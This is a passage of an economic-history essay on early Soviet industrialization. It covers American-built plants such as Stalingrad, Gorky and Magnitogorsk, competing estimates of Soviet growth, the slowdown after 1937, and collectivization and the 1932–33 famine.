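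The journalist Anna Louise Strong described an American foundry foreman whose knowledge went unused for months because he had nothing to do. After a new Soviet chief took over the shop and gave him responsibility, the share of castings rejected fell from 65–75 per cent to 10–19 per cent. Strong credited the American, but the change of chief may have mattered as much.

The plant also trained too few of its own people abroad. It had intended to send 82 to American factories but sent 36, most of whom were not due back until 1931, after production had started. Nearly all studied machining, assembly or toolmaking. Only one foundryman and one smith went, and casting and stamping later produced the most defective parts. Many of the engineers who went later ran the plant's most important departments.

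Recruiting workers inside the Soviet Union was hardly easier. A scheme was supposed to transfer 7,000 workers from elsewhere, but only 1,909 of them were working at the plant in April 1931. Poor food and crowded housing drove many away, and in November 1930 sewage got into the water supply and started a typhoid epidemic.

In 1931, its first full year, the plant produced half the planned output by value and 59 per cent of the planned number of tractors. In April 1932 managers reported that it had reached its design rate of 144 tractors a day, or about 50,000 a year if it ran almost every day. Output for 1932 was 66 per cent higher than in 1931 but only 72 per cent of the plan, so the April rate probably did not last. The cost per tractor fell by a fifth from 1931 to 1932, mainly because the plant used less material for each one.

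The factory took 11 months to build and another 22 to reach its design rate of 50,000 tractors a year, even briefly. According to an article from the University of Michigan, it was producing that many barely a year after construction was under way, but this confuses capacity with output.

### Ford at Gorky

The Ford Motor Company signed an agreement with the Soviet government in May 1929. Ford promised detailed plans and equipment for plants that would make 100,000 Model A cars and Model AA trucks a year. The main plant was at Nizhny Novgorod, renamed Gorky in 1932, and the Austin Company of Cleveland supervised its construction. Stepan Dybets, a Russian whom the United States had deported after the First World War, initially led the Soviet mission to Detroit.

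Ford shared its technology unusually freely. In *Forging Global Fordism*, the historian Stefan Link explains that the company charged no royalties on its patents and let foreign delegations watch production and return whenever they wanted to see newer methods. According to reviews of the book in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-28* (Lichtenstein, Ironside and colleagues, 2022), Link attributes this openness less to political sympathy than to Henry Ford's belief that technical progress should belong to everyone.

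Ford also had commercial reasons for the deal. It was about to replace the Model A with cars that had V-8 engines, and the Soviet order let it sell $3 million worth of equipment that it would otherwise have scrapped. At the official parity this was nearly 6 million gold rubles, about a seventh of Gorky's bill for imported equipment. On paper Ford still lost money, because the Soviet Union bought less than half of the vehicles it had agreed to take. Gorky began with the Model A just as Ford was abandoning it. This mattered little at first, because the country had few cars and trucks of any kind and the equipment had already been proven in Detroit.

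Unlike Stalingrad's workers, Gorky's had a chance to practise. A smaller plant in the city began assembling cars from imported parts in February 1930, almost two years before the main factory opened. American Heritage reports that Soviet officials then sent the Ford supervisor on a two-month holiday to the Black Sea to see whether the assembly plants could run without him. But assembly is the easiest part of making a car, and it did not teach the workers how to cast an engine block or stamp a body panel.

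The main plant had the usual delays and opened in January 1932 instead of October 1931. *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (Schultz 1990) cites newspaper reports of missing building materials in January 1930 and of imported cargo running a month late in April. By then the government had raised the target to 140,000 vehicles. In October 1930 one newspaper wrote that officials still did not know how many workers the new plants would need.

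At first the plant wasted materials and often turned out poor vehicles. Its managers soon dropped many of Ford's labour practices and pressed workers to exceed their quotas. Exceeding a quota can do harm on an assembly line, because if one worker makes twice as many doors as the next station can fit, the extra doors pile up. Link argues that Soviet factories ran such lines better during the Second World War, partly because they cut back on this kind of record-breaking.

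### Magnitogorsk and the Dnieper dam

Magnitogorsk, in the southern Urals, had a mountain rich in iron ore, few inhabitants and poor transport. *Spatial Revolution* (Crawford 2022) describes it as the government's model steel town. Planners based the plant on the steelworks at Gary, Indiana, and called for eight blast furnaces, 28 and later 42 steel furnaces, and three rolling mills. Arthur G. McKee & Company of Cleveland was the main foreign contractor, Koppers built the coke plant, and a German firm built the rolling mill. Soviet organizations were responsible for the steel furnaces, transport and water supply.

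With so many organizations on one site, a delay in any part could hold up the others. Supplies ran out without warning, and railways and cranes could not handle the loads. Unskilled workers misused the imported machinery, and managers under impossible deadlines falsified progress reports. By the end of 1932 the project was so far behind that the government postponed its completion to 1937, the end of the second five-year plan.

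John Scott, a young American who worked as a welder at Magnitogorsk, wrote the best-known account of the plant. In 1934 the blooming mill, which rolls ingots into smaller blocks, often shut down. A year later it could handle all the steel the furnaces made, and another rolling mill that had run poorly was also working at capacity. Scott estimated that in 1938 the wider regional project, which joined Magnitogorsk to the coalfields of Siberia, was producing about 45 per cent of what its planners intended. Even so, Magnitogorsk alone made more pig iron than Poland, Czechoslovakia and Italy together, though not enough to supply rails for the railways the region needed.

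The Dnieper dam was a simpler project, since a hydroelectric station needs relatively few people to run it. Construction began in 1927 under a Soviet chief, I. Aleksandrov, with the American Hugh Cooper as chief consulting engineer. Cooper spent only a month or two a year on the site but left American staff there. The station opened in May 1932 with the largest turbines in the world. Once all nine were running, they could supply about 570 megawatts. About 70 per cent of the hydroelectric equipment was American.

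General Electric built five of the nine generators, and a Leningrad factory built the other four under American supervision, so Soviet workers learned to make large generators while filling the order. This arrangement required a factory that could already do heavy electrical work. The tractor industry had no comparable factory.

### Kahn's Moscow office

Soviet engineers first visited Kahn in 1928, with an order for a $40 million tractor plant and an outline of another $2 billion worth of buildings, according to an account quoted in *A Cosmopolitan Project* (Buck-Morss, 2015). In 1930 his firm became consulting architect for Soviet industrial construction for two years and opened an office in Moscow, where about 25 of its architects and engineers worked. Time's *Art* reported that some 1,500 Soviet architects and engineers would draw up plans under Kahn's supervision.

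In Detroit, Kahn had already applied mass production to buildings by designing factories from standard components that designers could swap to suit the site, climate and available materials. The Moscow office supplied standard factory layouts with detailed drawings and specifications, and its staff adapted them to each site. A Soviet designer who had learned the system could use it again without consulting the Detroit office. The firm taught it on the job and in evening classes, training more than 3,000 Soviet staff, according to the University of Michigan article.

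The same article credits the Americans with building "upwards of 500 factories" in three years. According to the account in Buck-Morss, about a dozen were designed in Detroit and the rest in the "special office", so the figure of 500 depends almost entirely on what counts as the Moscow office's work. If 25 Americans oversaw 500 factories in two years with 1,500 Soviet staff, each factory received about five weeks of one American's time and about six years of Soviet working time. At that rate, Kahn's people could have set the standards and checked the drawings, but they could not have designed every plant.

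The historian Sonia Melnikova-Raich, who wrote the most detailed study of the contract, says that Kahn's firm advised on all industrial construction in the country, which allows a very broad count of the factories credited to it. More cautious accounts credit Kahn with hundreds of industrial buildings, a smaller claim because one factory can have many buildings. The firm estimates that Soviet designers later used its plans for thousands more factories. None of these figures shows how many plants the Soviet Union finished in those years or how well they worked. The 500 are best understood as factories planned mostly by Soviet staff under American supervision.

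The contract ended in 1932 after a dispute over renewal. Moscow wanted to pay in rubles, which Kahn could not spend in Detroit. The architectural historian Claire Zimmerman suggests that the government may also have no longer needed the firm, since it had the plans and people trained to use them. Both explanations are plausible, because the country's foreign debts were falling due and its own staff could continue the firm's work.

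### The price of a tractor industry

Rozengolts put the cost of equipping the tractor plants at 75 to 80 million gold rubles, about a third of the 225 million spent on foreign tractors. His figure covers 35 million for Stalingrad and 20 million each for Kharkiv and Chelyabinsk. He called it the cost of an automobile and tractor industry, but it leaves out the 65 million spent on the two car plants and the 20 million spent on a ball-bearing plant, which made parts that tractors need. Including the full cost of the ball-bearing plant would raise the total for tractors to at most 100 million, still less than half the cost of the imported tractors.

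The comparison leaves out some foreign spending that is harder to assign to the tractor plants, such as spending on metal. Imports of what the customs table calls pig iron rose from 34 million rubles in 1929 to 125 million in 1931, an increase larger than the equipment bill for all three tractor plants. Other factories used much of the metal, but some of the currency saved on finished tractors must have gone to buy materials for making them.

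The savings also came late. Tractor imports rose from 35 million rubles in 1929 to 80 million in 1931, when the Stalingrad plant was supposed to be supplying the farms. For two years the government paid both for the plant and for imports of the tractors it was failing to make. The Soviet Union was short of foreign currency and got through those years by borrowing. Once the plant could sustain its design rate, it would need only 160 days to match the 23,000 tractors imported for farms in 1930.

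One American instructor wrote that tractors good for ten years' work lasted only three seasons in the Soviet Union. At that rate, the farms needed far more tractors than the plans assumed. This does not favour importing tractors over making them at home, because he blamed the drivers, who would have ruined imported ones just as quickly. In November 1932 Commercial Motor's *New Light on THE SOVIET INDUSTRY* reported few spare parts and more than 100,000 tractors awaiting repair at the start of the harvest. That number looks too high, because the whole country had only about 200,000 tractors two years later. The shortage of spare parts is easier to believe, since the targets rewarded complete tractors.

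### Whose technology was it?

Sutton (1971) makes the strongest claim for foreign influence in *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development 1930 to 1945*. After what he called a thorough search, he found only two major items of Soviet origin in those years, a synthetic rubber and a type of steam boiler. He also listed a handful of lesser designs, including several aircraft and a machine gun. He concluded that everything else had come from the West.

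This claim about where designs originated has several weaknesses. The result of such a search depends on what counts as a new design, because a machine with a foreign ancestor and many Soviet changes could be classed as either foreign or Soviet. Most latecomers would also do badly on this test. The United States borrowed heavily from Europe for about a century before it led the world in production, yet few people conclude that its industry was British. The test also leaves out the work of making a design function in a new place. The Stalingrad plant had American drawings, American steel frames and several hundred American advisers, but still took almost two years to reach its planned rate of production.

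Other historians argue that techniques travelled in both directions. *Assembling Fordizm* (2014) describes how workers, managers and engineers moved between Detroit and Soviet factories and changed practices in both. It also cites the historian Lewis Siegelbaum, who warned against the "creeping imperialism of Western standards", the habit of judging Soviet products only against American ones.

These objections weaken Sutton's verdict on Soviet industry as a whole more than his evidence about design. Nothing in the history of these four plants suggests that the Soviet Union could have designed them alone by 1932. Link argues similarly, from different evidence, that countries that industrialize late have to get technology and capital from the powers they hope to challenge. Sutton's figures help little in judging whether Soviet workers could run a modern factory, but they help much more in judging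 how the country would have managed without foreign designs.

### What the engineers left behind

The number of foreigners at Stalingrad fell from more than 300 in the spring of 1930 to 184 in September 1931 and 147 at the start of 1933. By then the newer plants were relying on shorter visits. Commercial Motor reported that Chelyabinsk began making copies of an American Caterpillar tractor in 1933, without paying royalties, after 18 Soviet engineers had toured the United States.

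The later tractor plants also required less foreign currency. Kharkiv, which like Stalingrad made an International Harvester model, needed 20 million rubles' worth of imported equipment, compared with 35 million for Stalingrad. Soviet factories may have supplied more of the machinery, or Kharkiv may have reused earlier designs. Falling world prices and differences in capacity could also explain part of the gap, so the gap does not measure how much anyone had learned.

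Soviet engineers also became better at copying. Sutton counts the American Warner & Swasey turret lathe as a successful transfer. A Moscow factory was able to make its own version of this precise machine, but it kept the interwar design in production from 1932 to 1950. Sutton's example of a failure is a process for making sulphuric acid, which required engineers to reproduce a chemical reaction as well as the shape of the equipment.

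Soviet engineers had asked for especially deep foundations at the tractor plants, citing the harsh winters. In the late 1930s, the plants began producing tanks on those reinforced floors.

Foreign engineers handed over most of their remaining responsibilities in 1936 and 1937. By then young Soviet engineers had several years' experience of running the equipment, and officials had begun to accuse the foreigners of obstruction. Soviet citizens who had worked with the foreigners soon came under suspicion too. A disproportionate number of the victims of the mass arrests and executions of the late 1930s had foreign connections. Dybets, who had gone to Detroit to learn how Ford made cars, was among those who died.

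## Soviet growth before and after machine imports collapsed

In 1933 the Soviet Union spent less than a third as much on imports as in 1931, and many of the foreign engineers at the new factories had gone home. Trade stayed low for the rest of the decade. The years from 1933 to 1940 are therefore the closest Soviet example of an economy expanding without outside suppliers of machines, materials or skills. If Soviet industry had needed a steady flow of foreign machines, its growth should have slowed soon after 1933.

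### The growth record

Almost no Western economist could reproduce the growth that Soviet statisticians reported. After the Second World War, several American scholars rebuilt the figures from data on individual products and prices. Abram Bergson estimated national product, as did Richard Moorsteen and Raymond Powell, while *Some Details of Growth* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) concentrated on industry. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) compares the main series, which imply the following average growth, in per cent a year.

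| Series | 1928–32 | 1932–37 | 1937–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income, official | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| National product, Moorsteen and Powell | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Industry, official | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Industry, Moorsteen and Powell | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Industry, Nutter and colleagues | 9 | 15 | 4 |

In the official figures, the economy grew at a steady pace until 1937. Moorsteen and Powell estimate that industry grew by half during the first five-year plan, but national product grew by only a tenth because farming was in crisis. Most of the growth came later. In his history of the command economy, Harrison finds that four fifths of the rise in income per head between 1913 and 1940 came in the four years from 1934 to 1937.

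Estimates of national product disagree on whether growth then slowed. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Was Stalin Necessary?*, reports two reconstructions by the CIA and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They put growth at 5.4 to 6.2 per cent a year for 1928–37 and at 3.9 to 6.3 per cent for 1937–40. Every series for industry in the table slows. Even these lower rates overstate industrial growth in the last period, because in 1939 and 1940 the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states and about half of Poland and began counting their factories as its own. Nutter and colleagues conclude that without those territories, industrial output would have grown very little after 1937, if at all.

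### Why the choice of prices matters

Economists have to value flour and lathes in rubles to add them together, so the growth rate they calculate depends on which year's prices they use. Suppose a country makes 900 sacks of flour and 10 lathes in 1928, and 990 sacks and 100 lathes in 1937. A sack costs 1 ruble in both years, but mass production cuts the price of a lathe from 10 rubles to 4. At 1928 prices, total output almost doubles, from 1,000 rubles to 1,990. At 1937 prices, the same output rises only 48 per cent, from 940 rubles to 1,390.

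The products that grow fastest are usually the ones that become cheaper, so measuring output at early prices tends to give higher growth. Bergson's estimate of Soviet national product in 1937 is 2.75 times the 1928 level at 1928 prices but only 1.62 times at 1937 prices, which implies growth of about 12 per cent a year at the earlier prices and 5.5 per cent at the later ones. Both rates are valid. The 1928 prices value a truck at what it cost when the country made hardly any, and the 1937 prices at what it cost once Gorky was producing them in quantity. A common compromise is to multiply the two ratios and take the square root, which here gives growth of nearly 9 per cent a year.

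Official statisticians valued output at what they called the unchanged prices of 1926/27. They usually valued products introduced later at the prices set when a factory first made them, when batches were small and costs high. Managers had a reason to keep these prices high because their output targets were set in rubles. Prices in general also rose three- to fivefold from 1928 to 1937, so new products entered the index at inflated values while old ones kept their 1926/27 prices. By 1937, heavy industry, defence and machine building made up 50 per cent of industrial output in official prices but only 35 per cent in the prices that factories actually charged.

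The official index also left small workshops out of the 1928 figure, although they made about a fifth of industrial output. As factories took over their trades, production that had previously gone uncounted entered the statistics as growth. Nutter and colleagues give the example of boots and shoes, where factory output rose from 24 million pairs in 1928 to 80 million in 1933, while small workshops' output fell from 79 million pairs to 11 million. Total output therefore fell by 12 per cent.

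The lowest estimate is not necessarily the most reliable, because Western indexes tend to miss improvements in quality, especially in machinery, as Harrison points out. An index that counts tractors treats the International model of the 1930s as equal to the Fordson copy it replaced, though the International was twice as heavy and powerful. Moorsteen tried to allow for such changes. Harrison's average of Moorsteen's results shows civilian machinery output rising about thirteenfold from 1928 to 1937, compared with about tenfold in the official figures once small workshops are included. Official statistics therefore may not have exaggerated the growth of machinery output before the war, but they did exaggerate the growth of industry as a whole by giving machinery too much weight and overstating the growth of consumer goods.

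Measuring output in physical quantities avoids the problem of prices. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) reports that between 1928 and 1940 output of pig iron rose about 4.5 times, electricity 9 times and machine tools 20 times. These figures ignore quality, since a simple lathe and an automatic one each count as one machine tool. They also cover the products the government cared about most. *Soviet economic development, 1928–1965* (Davies, 2010) cites a Western estimate that total industrial output trebled over the same period.

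### Growth after imports fell

The yearly figures suggest that Soviet industry could grow without a continuous supply of foreign machines. Nutter and colleagues estimate that civilian industrial output grew by 14 per cent in 1929 and 15 per cent in 1930. Growth then halved in 1931, when imports were at their peak, and stopped in 1932. It resumed at 6 per cent in 1933 and reached 20, 18 and 17 per cent in 1934, 1935 and 1936, when the country was importing far less.

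But machines bought in one year may not produce anything until several years later, as the delays at Stalingrad and Magnitogorsk showed. The Soviets finished many of the first plan's large projects in the mid-1930s. The boom of 1934–36 therefore came partly from machines imported in 1929–32, and better harvests also helped. The boom shows that industry could grow fast for several years with few new imports, but not that it could have done so without the earlier ones.

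An economy that has to make its own machines depends above all on how fast its machine industry grows. The evidence on Soviet machinery is less favourable than the totals for industry suggest. Moorsteen's estimates, which Harrison considers the best available, put the growth of civilian machinery output at 39 per cent a year in 1928–32 and 19 per cent in 1932–37, at 1937 prices. The official rate falls similarly, from 41 to 22 per cent. Nutter and colleagues find almost no change, with growth of about 31 per cent a year in both periods at 1928 prices, or about 16 per cent at 1955 prices. Nutter called any index of Soviet machinery "largely arbitrary and unreliable".

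Some slowing was likely in any case, because a small industry can double its output by opening a few large plants. But machine building still grew fast after 1932, doubling in a little under five years at the lowest of these rates and in about two and a half at the highest. Moorsteen's rate, which implies doubling in about four years, is close to the 20 per cent a year that Feldman's model gave with Allen's figures for producer goods.

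### Machine tools made at home

The machine industry began this period with a large stock of foreign equipment, which it could keep using long after the government stopped buying more. *Russia's Economic Growth* reports that a census in April 1932 found 227,000 lathes in Soviet machine shops, 68,000 of them from before the Revolution. If nearly all of the 70,000 lathes imported under the first plan were in place by then, recent imports made up about three in ten of the country's lathes. The imports were also better than the prerevolutionary lathes, because the Soviet Union had been buying fast automatic and semi-automatic models, whereas tsarist Russia had mostly bought and made small ones.

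Soviet spending on foreign equipment fell by about three quarters between 1931 and 1933, while civilian machinery output roughly doubled, according to Nutter and colleagues. Spending on imported equipment therefore fell by about seven eighths relative to domestic machinery output. The number of imported machines probably fell less than spending did, because world prices were also falling.

Machines also became cheaper to make. Moorsteen found that machinery prices fell between 1928 and 1937 when weighted by each product's importance in 1937, while prices in the whole economy roughly tripled on a similar basis. Relative to other goods, machines therefore cost at most about a third of what they had in 1928. Most of the improvement came from tractors and motor vehicles, whose prices fell by more than half as their share of machinery output rose from 1 per cent to 37 per cent.

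These prices are an uncertain guide to production costs, because the government set them and part of the contrast comes from the soaring price of food. The economist Grigorii Khanin objected that Moorsteen gave too much weight to products just moving from trial batches to mass production. He thought products already in mass production, such as locomotives, were a better guide, and their prices rose. Harrison answers that the move to mass production was a real saving and belongs in the index. Both points matter for an economy that has to supply itself, because Soviet factories learned to make new products much more cheaply, but the evidence does not show a similar fall in the cost of machines they already knew how to make.

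Some imports continued because Soviet factories could not replace them. Hansard (1933), the record of British parliamentary debates, puts British exports of metal-working machine tools to the Soviet Union at £1.43 million in 1931 and £2.55 million in 1932. This was a rise of 78 per cent in a year when total Soviet imports fell by more than a third. Some of the 1932 deliveries must have been ordered in earlier years, but the Soviet government evidently protected machine tools while cutting other purchases. It also kept buying metals that Soviet mines and smelters could not supply enough of, such as copper, tin and nickel. In 1937 the nonferrous metals industry reached only about 59 per cent of its target.

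A country can have a successful machine-tool industry and still import machine tools. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, observes that industrial countries are both the largest importers and the main suppliers. A country may make ordinary lathes in large numbers but import a grinding machine that it needs only a few of. Soviet shortages, however, went beyond a few specialized machines, despite a twentyfold rise in output. CIA's *Machine Tool Building in the USSR* describes a shortage of metal-cutting machine tools before the war that eased only after 1945, when the Soviet Union took large numbers from dismantled German factories and as reparations.

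### How shortages moved through the economy

Metal was the first serious shortage. During the first plan, machinery output grew by almost a third a year, while iron and steel output grew by 11 per cent. Machine works could not keep expanding three times as fast as their metal supply. In 1932 machine building slightly exceeded its target, but iron and steel reached only 73 per cent of theirs. New blast furnaces then raised metal output by 22 per cent a year during the second plan, but between 1937 and 1940 it grew by only 1 per cent a year. By then the new steelworks needed more than the mines and quarries could supply, and Soviet officials were blaming shortages of iron ore, manganese, lime and the heat-resistant bricks that line furnaces.

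Ore, coal and grain all had to travel by rail, but the railways were so short of steel that when Stalin asked the American ambassador for rails in December 1933, he was willing to take used ones. Later in the decade the railways also lost experienced managers. In November 1938, only 24 per cent of the people in key railway posts had held them for at least a year (Katz 1975, *Purges and Production*).

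Industrial employment, in full-time equivalents, rose from 5.4 million in 1928 to 8.7 million in 1933. Most of the newcomers had never worked in a factory, and many soon left, as they did at Stalingrad. Output per worker fell in eight of the nine industrial branches for which Nutter and colleagues have figures, including by more than 7 per cent a year in construction materials. The exception was civilian machinery, which received much of the new equipment.

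The government made these shortages worse by starting too many building projects. Between 1930 and 1933, output of construction materials fell by about 10 per cent while the government pressed ahead with the first plan's large projects. If ten factories each need 100 wagons of cement and the country has only 500, the government can finish five factories or half-build all ten, which uses just as much cement but produces nothing. In the mid-1930s the government finished many of the projects it had already begun, so output could rise quickly without a matching rise in new investment.

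Planners chose which industries would go short of materials. They held prices too low for supply to meet demand, and rationed steel, coal and machines, serving favoured users first. If tractor works and steelworks received all the metal they asked for, makers of ploughs and household goods had to manage with what was left. The 1932 results reflect these priorities, with machinery output at 102 per cent of its target, chemicals at 63 per cent and consumer goods at 60 per cent. Output of farm machinery other than tractors peaked in 1930 and fell until 1933.

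Priorities could change quickly. Farm machinery output, including tractors, fell by almost half between 1936 and 1937, and by 1940 was less than a quarter of the 1936 level. Some of the tractor plants had begun making tanks. The government didn't have enough foreign currency to import whatever was scarcest, so officials could only choose which users went short, and the neglected industries often supplied something that the favoured ones would soon need. When planners favoured machine works over ore mines, for example, machine output rose for a few years, and then the works ran short of steel.

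### The slowdown after 1937

Economists disagree about what caused the sharp slowdown in industry. Some blame rearmament. Stanley Cohn, for example, argued that the threat from Hitler forced the Soviet leadership to move resources into weapons on a massive scale. Others blame Stalin's purges, the mass arrests that peaked in 1937 and 1938.

Nutter and colleagues estimate that arms output grew about twenty-five times between 1933 and 1937 and then more than doubled by 1940. They calculate that the arms industry added a million workers after 1937. If those people had worked in civilian industry, civilian output would have risen by 10 or 11 per cent over the three years to 1940 rather than by about 2 per cent. But total industrial output, including weapons, would have been about the same. It would have risen by half at the growth rate of the second plan.

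This calculation accounts only for the transfer of workers. It leaves out the scarce metal and skilled engineers used to make weapons, as well as the growth of the armed forces from under 1.5 million people in 1937 to over 4 million in mid-1941. It also leaves out the later effects of building fewer civilian machines. Civilian machinery output fell by 30 per cent from 1937 to 1940 according to Nutter and colleagues, or by 11 per cent according to Moorsteen. Each lathe that a factory did not build in 1938 meant fewer machines in 1940, so rearmament would have slowed growth for longer than the transfer of workers suggests.

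Nutter and colleagues' second argument against rearmament as the main cause is that industry grew no faster after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Germany in August 1939, even though witnesses they cite said military preparations then slackened. But their own index shows arms output rising by 32 per cent in 1939 and 26 per cent in 1940. The earlier years support them better, since arms output grew fastest during the boom of 1934–36.

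The timing of the purges fits the slowdown well. Civilian output growth fell from 17 per cent in 1936 to 6 per cent in 1937 and 3 per cent in 1938. About 97 per cent of the directors of heavy-industry firms were party members, and Katz estimates that the party expelled 246,000 members in 1937 and 1938. In those years more than 5,000 new executives took charge of heavy-industry enterprises and the offices above them. Of the 4,000 specialists who finished technical college in the second quarter of 1938, 816 went straight into executive posts. Soviet historians admitted in a 1960s work that "groundless mass repressions" had harmed management and helped cause the shortages of iron ore and coke. They were writing after Stalin's death, when blaming him was easier, but they had no obvious reason to single out ore and coke.

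The purges probably explain the sudden drop better than rearmament does, although nobody has precisely separated their effects. Nutter and colleagues also lean towards the purges but doubt that they explain everything. The lack of imports could also have contributed if foreign machines were wearing out or Soviet engineers had few new designs to copy. But either problem would normally build up over several years and could hardly cut growth by almost two thirds in a single year. The late 1930s are therefore a poor test of whether growth eventually slows in a nearly closed economy, because the government was arresting its managers at the same time.

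### Growth from labour and capital, and growth in productivity

Nutter and colleagues attribute growth under the first five-year plan mainly to extra workers, and growth under the second to higher output per worker. Their figures for the second plan (1933–37) support this only in part. Industrial employment rose by more than 40 per cent and output per worker by about 31 per cent, so extra workers still accounted for slightly more than half of the growth. Between 1937 and 1940, employment rose by only 7 per cent. Output per worker still grew by 1.4 per cent a year, but only because people worked about 25 per cent longer. Output per hour fell by almost 6 per cent a year.

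Output per worker can also rise because each worker has more machinery. Economists therefore calculate total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Cheremukhin and colleagues give labour a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3 outside farming. With these weights, if a country doubles its capital and employs 50 per cent more workers, output should rise by about 64 per cent with no change in productivity. If output rises by only 50 per cent, total factor productivity has fallen by about 8 per cent.

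Soviet total factor productivity fell steeply in the early 1930s and then partly recovered, but Cheremukhin and colleagues find that outside farming it fell again between 1936 and 1940. Half-built factories, idle machines and inexperienced workers would all have lowered it. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) concludes that growth came mainly from moving labour and capital from farms to factories, while productivity within each sector fell behind its tsarist-era trend.

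Moving workers out of farming could raise national output a great deal even if neither farming nor the rest of the economy became more efficient. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, farming employed 87 per cent of the workforce in 1928 but produced only 48 per cent of national output. The average worker outside farming therefore produced about seven times as much as the average farm worker. If each worker who moved produced as much as the average non-farm worker, moving a fifth of the workforce would raise national output by 69 per cent.

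That estimate is very sensitive to farming's share of the workforce, which Cheremukhin and colleagues put at 74 per cent in 1928 and 54 per cent in 1940. The same calculation starting from 74 per cent gives a gain of 27 per cent. Both versions assume that a new arrival from the village produces as much as an experienced worker and has as much machinery. At first neither was true, which is one reason output per worker fell during the first plan. Each move also raises output only once. After 1937, fewer new workers joined industry and output per hour fell, so Soviet industry had little source of growth left except longer hours.

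## The human cost of Soviet growth, and estimates of the alternatives

The Soviet Union built most of its new factories by reducing the share of output that households consumed. According to Harrison, household consumption fell from four fifths of national spending in 1913 to barely more than half in 1940, with most of the fall between 1928 and 1937. The share going to investment, weapons and other government spending rose by the same amount. Output per head was 50 per cent higher in 1940 than in 1913, so the average person consumed about as much as before. If output per head was 100 in 1913 and 150 in 1940, consumption per head was 80 in 1913 and between 75 and 80 in 1940. The comparison is rough because the two shares are measured in different prices.

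Economists disagree about whether consumption rose or fell after 1928. Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that Bergson and another economist, Janet Chapman, found that consumption per head fell and did not regain its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, estimates instead that it rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. He agrees that real wages fell in most urban jobs, but average consumption could still rise because so many people moved to the cities, where even a badly paid worker consumed more than a peasant. For example, if 20 people in 100 live in cities and consume 200 each, while villagers consume 100 each, the average is 120. If urban consumption then drops to 180 but 40 people live in cities, the average rises to 132, even though only the people who moved consume more than before.

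Much of the dispute concerns food. Allen estimates how much of the harvest was left for people to eat, and gets 2,500 calories per person a day in the late 1920s and 2,900 in the late 1930s. Any error in his figures for the harvest or animal feed directly affects this estimate. In 2018, Davies and his co-authors rejected Allen's figures and used Soviet surveys of what households ate. Another historian's analysis of the surveys suggests that farm families consumed about 20 per cent fewer calories in 1937 than in the mid-1920s. The surveys are more direct evidence about diet, and they make Allen's large increase hard to accept. Life expectancy rose during the 1930s, by three years for men and five for women in the series Allen cites, but better public health could explain that without better food.

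### How the state took control of grain

From 1921 to 1928, under the New Economic Policy (NEP), peasants farmed their own plots, paid a tax and sold what they could spare, while the state kept large industry and the banks. By 1927 this trade was breaking down. Factories were making so many investment goods that peasants had little to buy, and therefore little reason to sell grain at the low prices the state offered. In 1928 Stalin and other leaders travelled to the Urals and Siberia and had officials take grain by force. The government extended compulsory deliveries to the whole country in 1929.

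The seizures made food scarcer, which raised its price on the remaining free markets. Party leaders took the higher prices as proof of sabotage and ordered more seizures. Hungry peasants ate their livestock's feed, and then ate the livestock. So many horses died that ploughing and harvesting suffered, and the state had to use some of the tractors from Stalingrad and the other plants just to replace the draught power its policy had destroyed.

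In February 1930 the government also ordered the removal of the kulaks, its name for the more prosperous peasants, and eventually resettled or imprisoned two million people. The villages lost many of their most productive farmers. Peasants resisted on a large scale. Cheremukhin and colleagues cite a count of 63 peasant riots in 1926 and 1927 together, 1,300 in 1929, and more than 6,500 in March 1930 alone, with 1.4 million people taking part.

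Collectivization merged family farms into large collective ones. The first five-year plan aimed to collectivize at most a fifth of peasant households, but officials had collectivized half of all family farms by early 1930. They retreated for a time, then reached 90 per cent by 1936. The state kept the tractors in its own local depots and used them to work the collective farms' fields in return for part of the crop. From 1931 peasants could also farm small allotments and sell the produce freely, and these allotments became an important source of vegetables and eggs for the cities.

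Harrison considers the most important change to be who had first claim on the grain. Family farmers had decided how much to eat and then sold the rest, so a bad harvest left the towns short. Collective farms had to deliver what the state required before their members divided the remainder, so the shortage now fell on the village. In 1931, when the state took slightly more from a smaller harvest, the grain left in the countryside for food, seed and animals fell by about 23 per cent.

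### The famine of 1932–33

Historians' estimates of the deaths range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Zhuravskaya and colleagues use the midpoint, 7.9 million. This is not necessarily more accurate than other estimates, because it depends only on the lowest and highest figures. Harrison estimates around six million. Ukraine had the most deaths, and Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. The North Caucasus and the Volga region also suffered badly.

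Poor harvests, procurement and exports all reduced the grain available to villagers, but Allen's calorie figures suggest that the shortage alone would not have killed millions. He estimates that 2,022 calories per person a day were available in 1932, which is low but close to his average of 2,100 for 1895–1910. He also writes that 1932 was hardly worse than 1929, when he says 2,030 calories were available, but this is hard to reconcile with his figure of 2,500 for the late 1920s, so the comparison with the tsarist years is more reliable. If everyone had received a similar ration in 1932, people would have gone hungry, but far fewer would have starved.

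Regional evidence also points to distribution. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) finds that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine. It finds no tendency for less productive regions to have higher mortality, which would be expected if poor harvests had been the main cause. Mortality was higher where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, including outside Ukraine. The state planned to take more grain from those regions, and did. Restrictions on migration worsened the famine by keeping people from leaving in search of food.

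In an earlier version of the paper, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2021) estimated that anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy explained up to 92 per cent of famine deaths in Ukraine, and 77 per cent in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus combined. About half of this effect came through grain procurement. The calculation leaves out Kazakhstan.

Scholars disagree about how much the weather contributed to the famine. Harrison writes that poor weather in 1932 triggered it, whereas Markevich, Naumenko and colleagues conclude in *The Soviet Great Famine, 1931--33* that bad weather contributed little. Whatever the weather's effect, the government was responsible for the grain procurement and also partly for the smaller harvest, because collectivization had deprived the villages of their horses and many of their best farmers.

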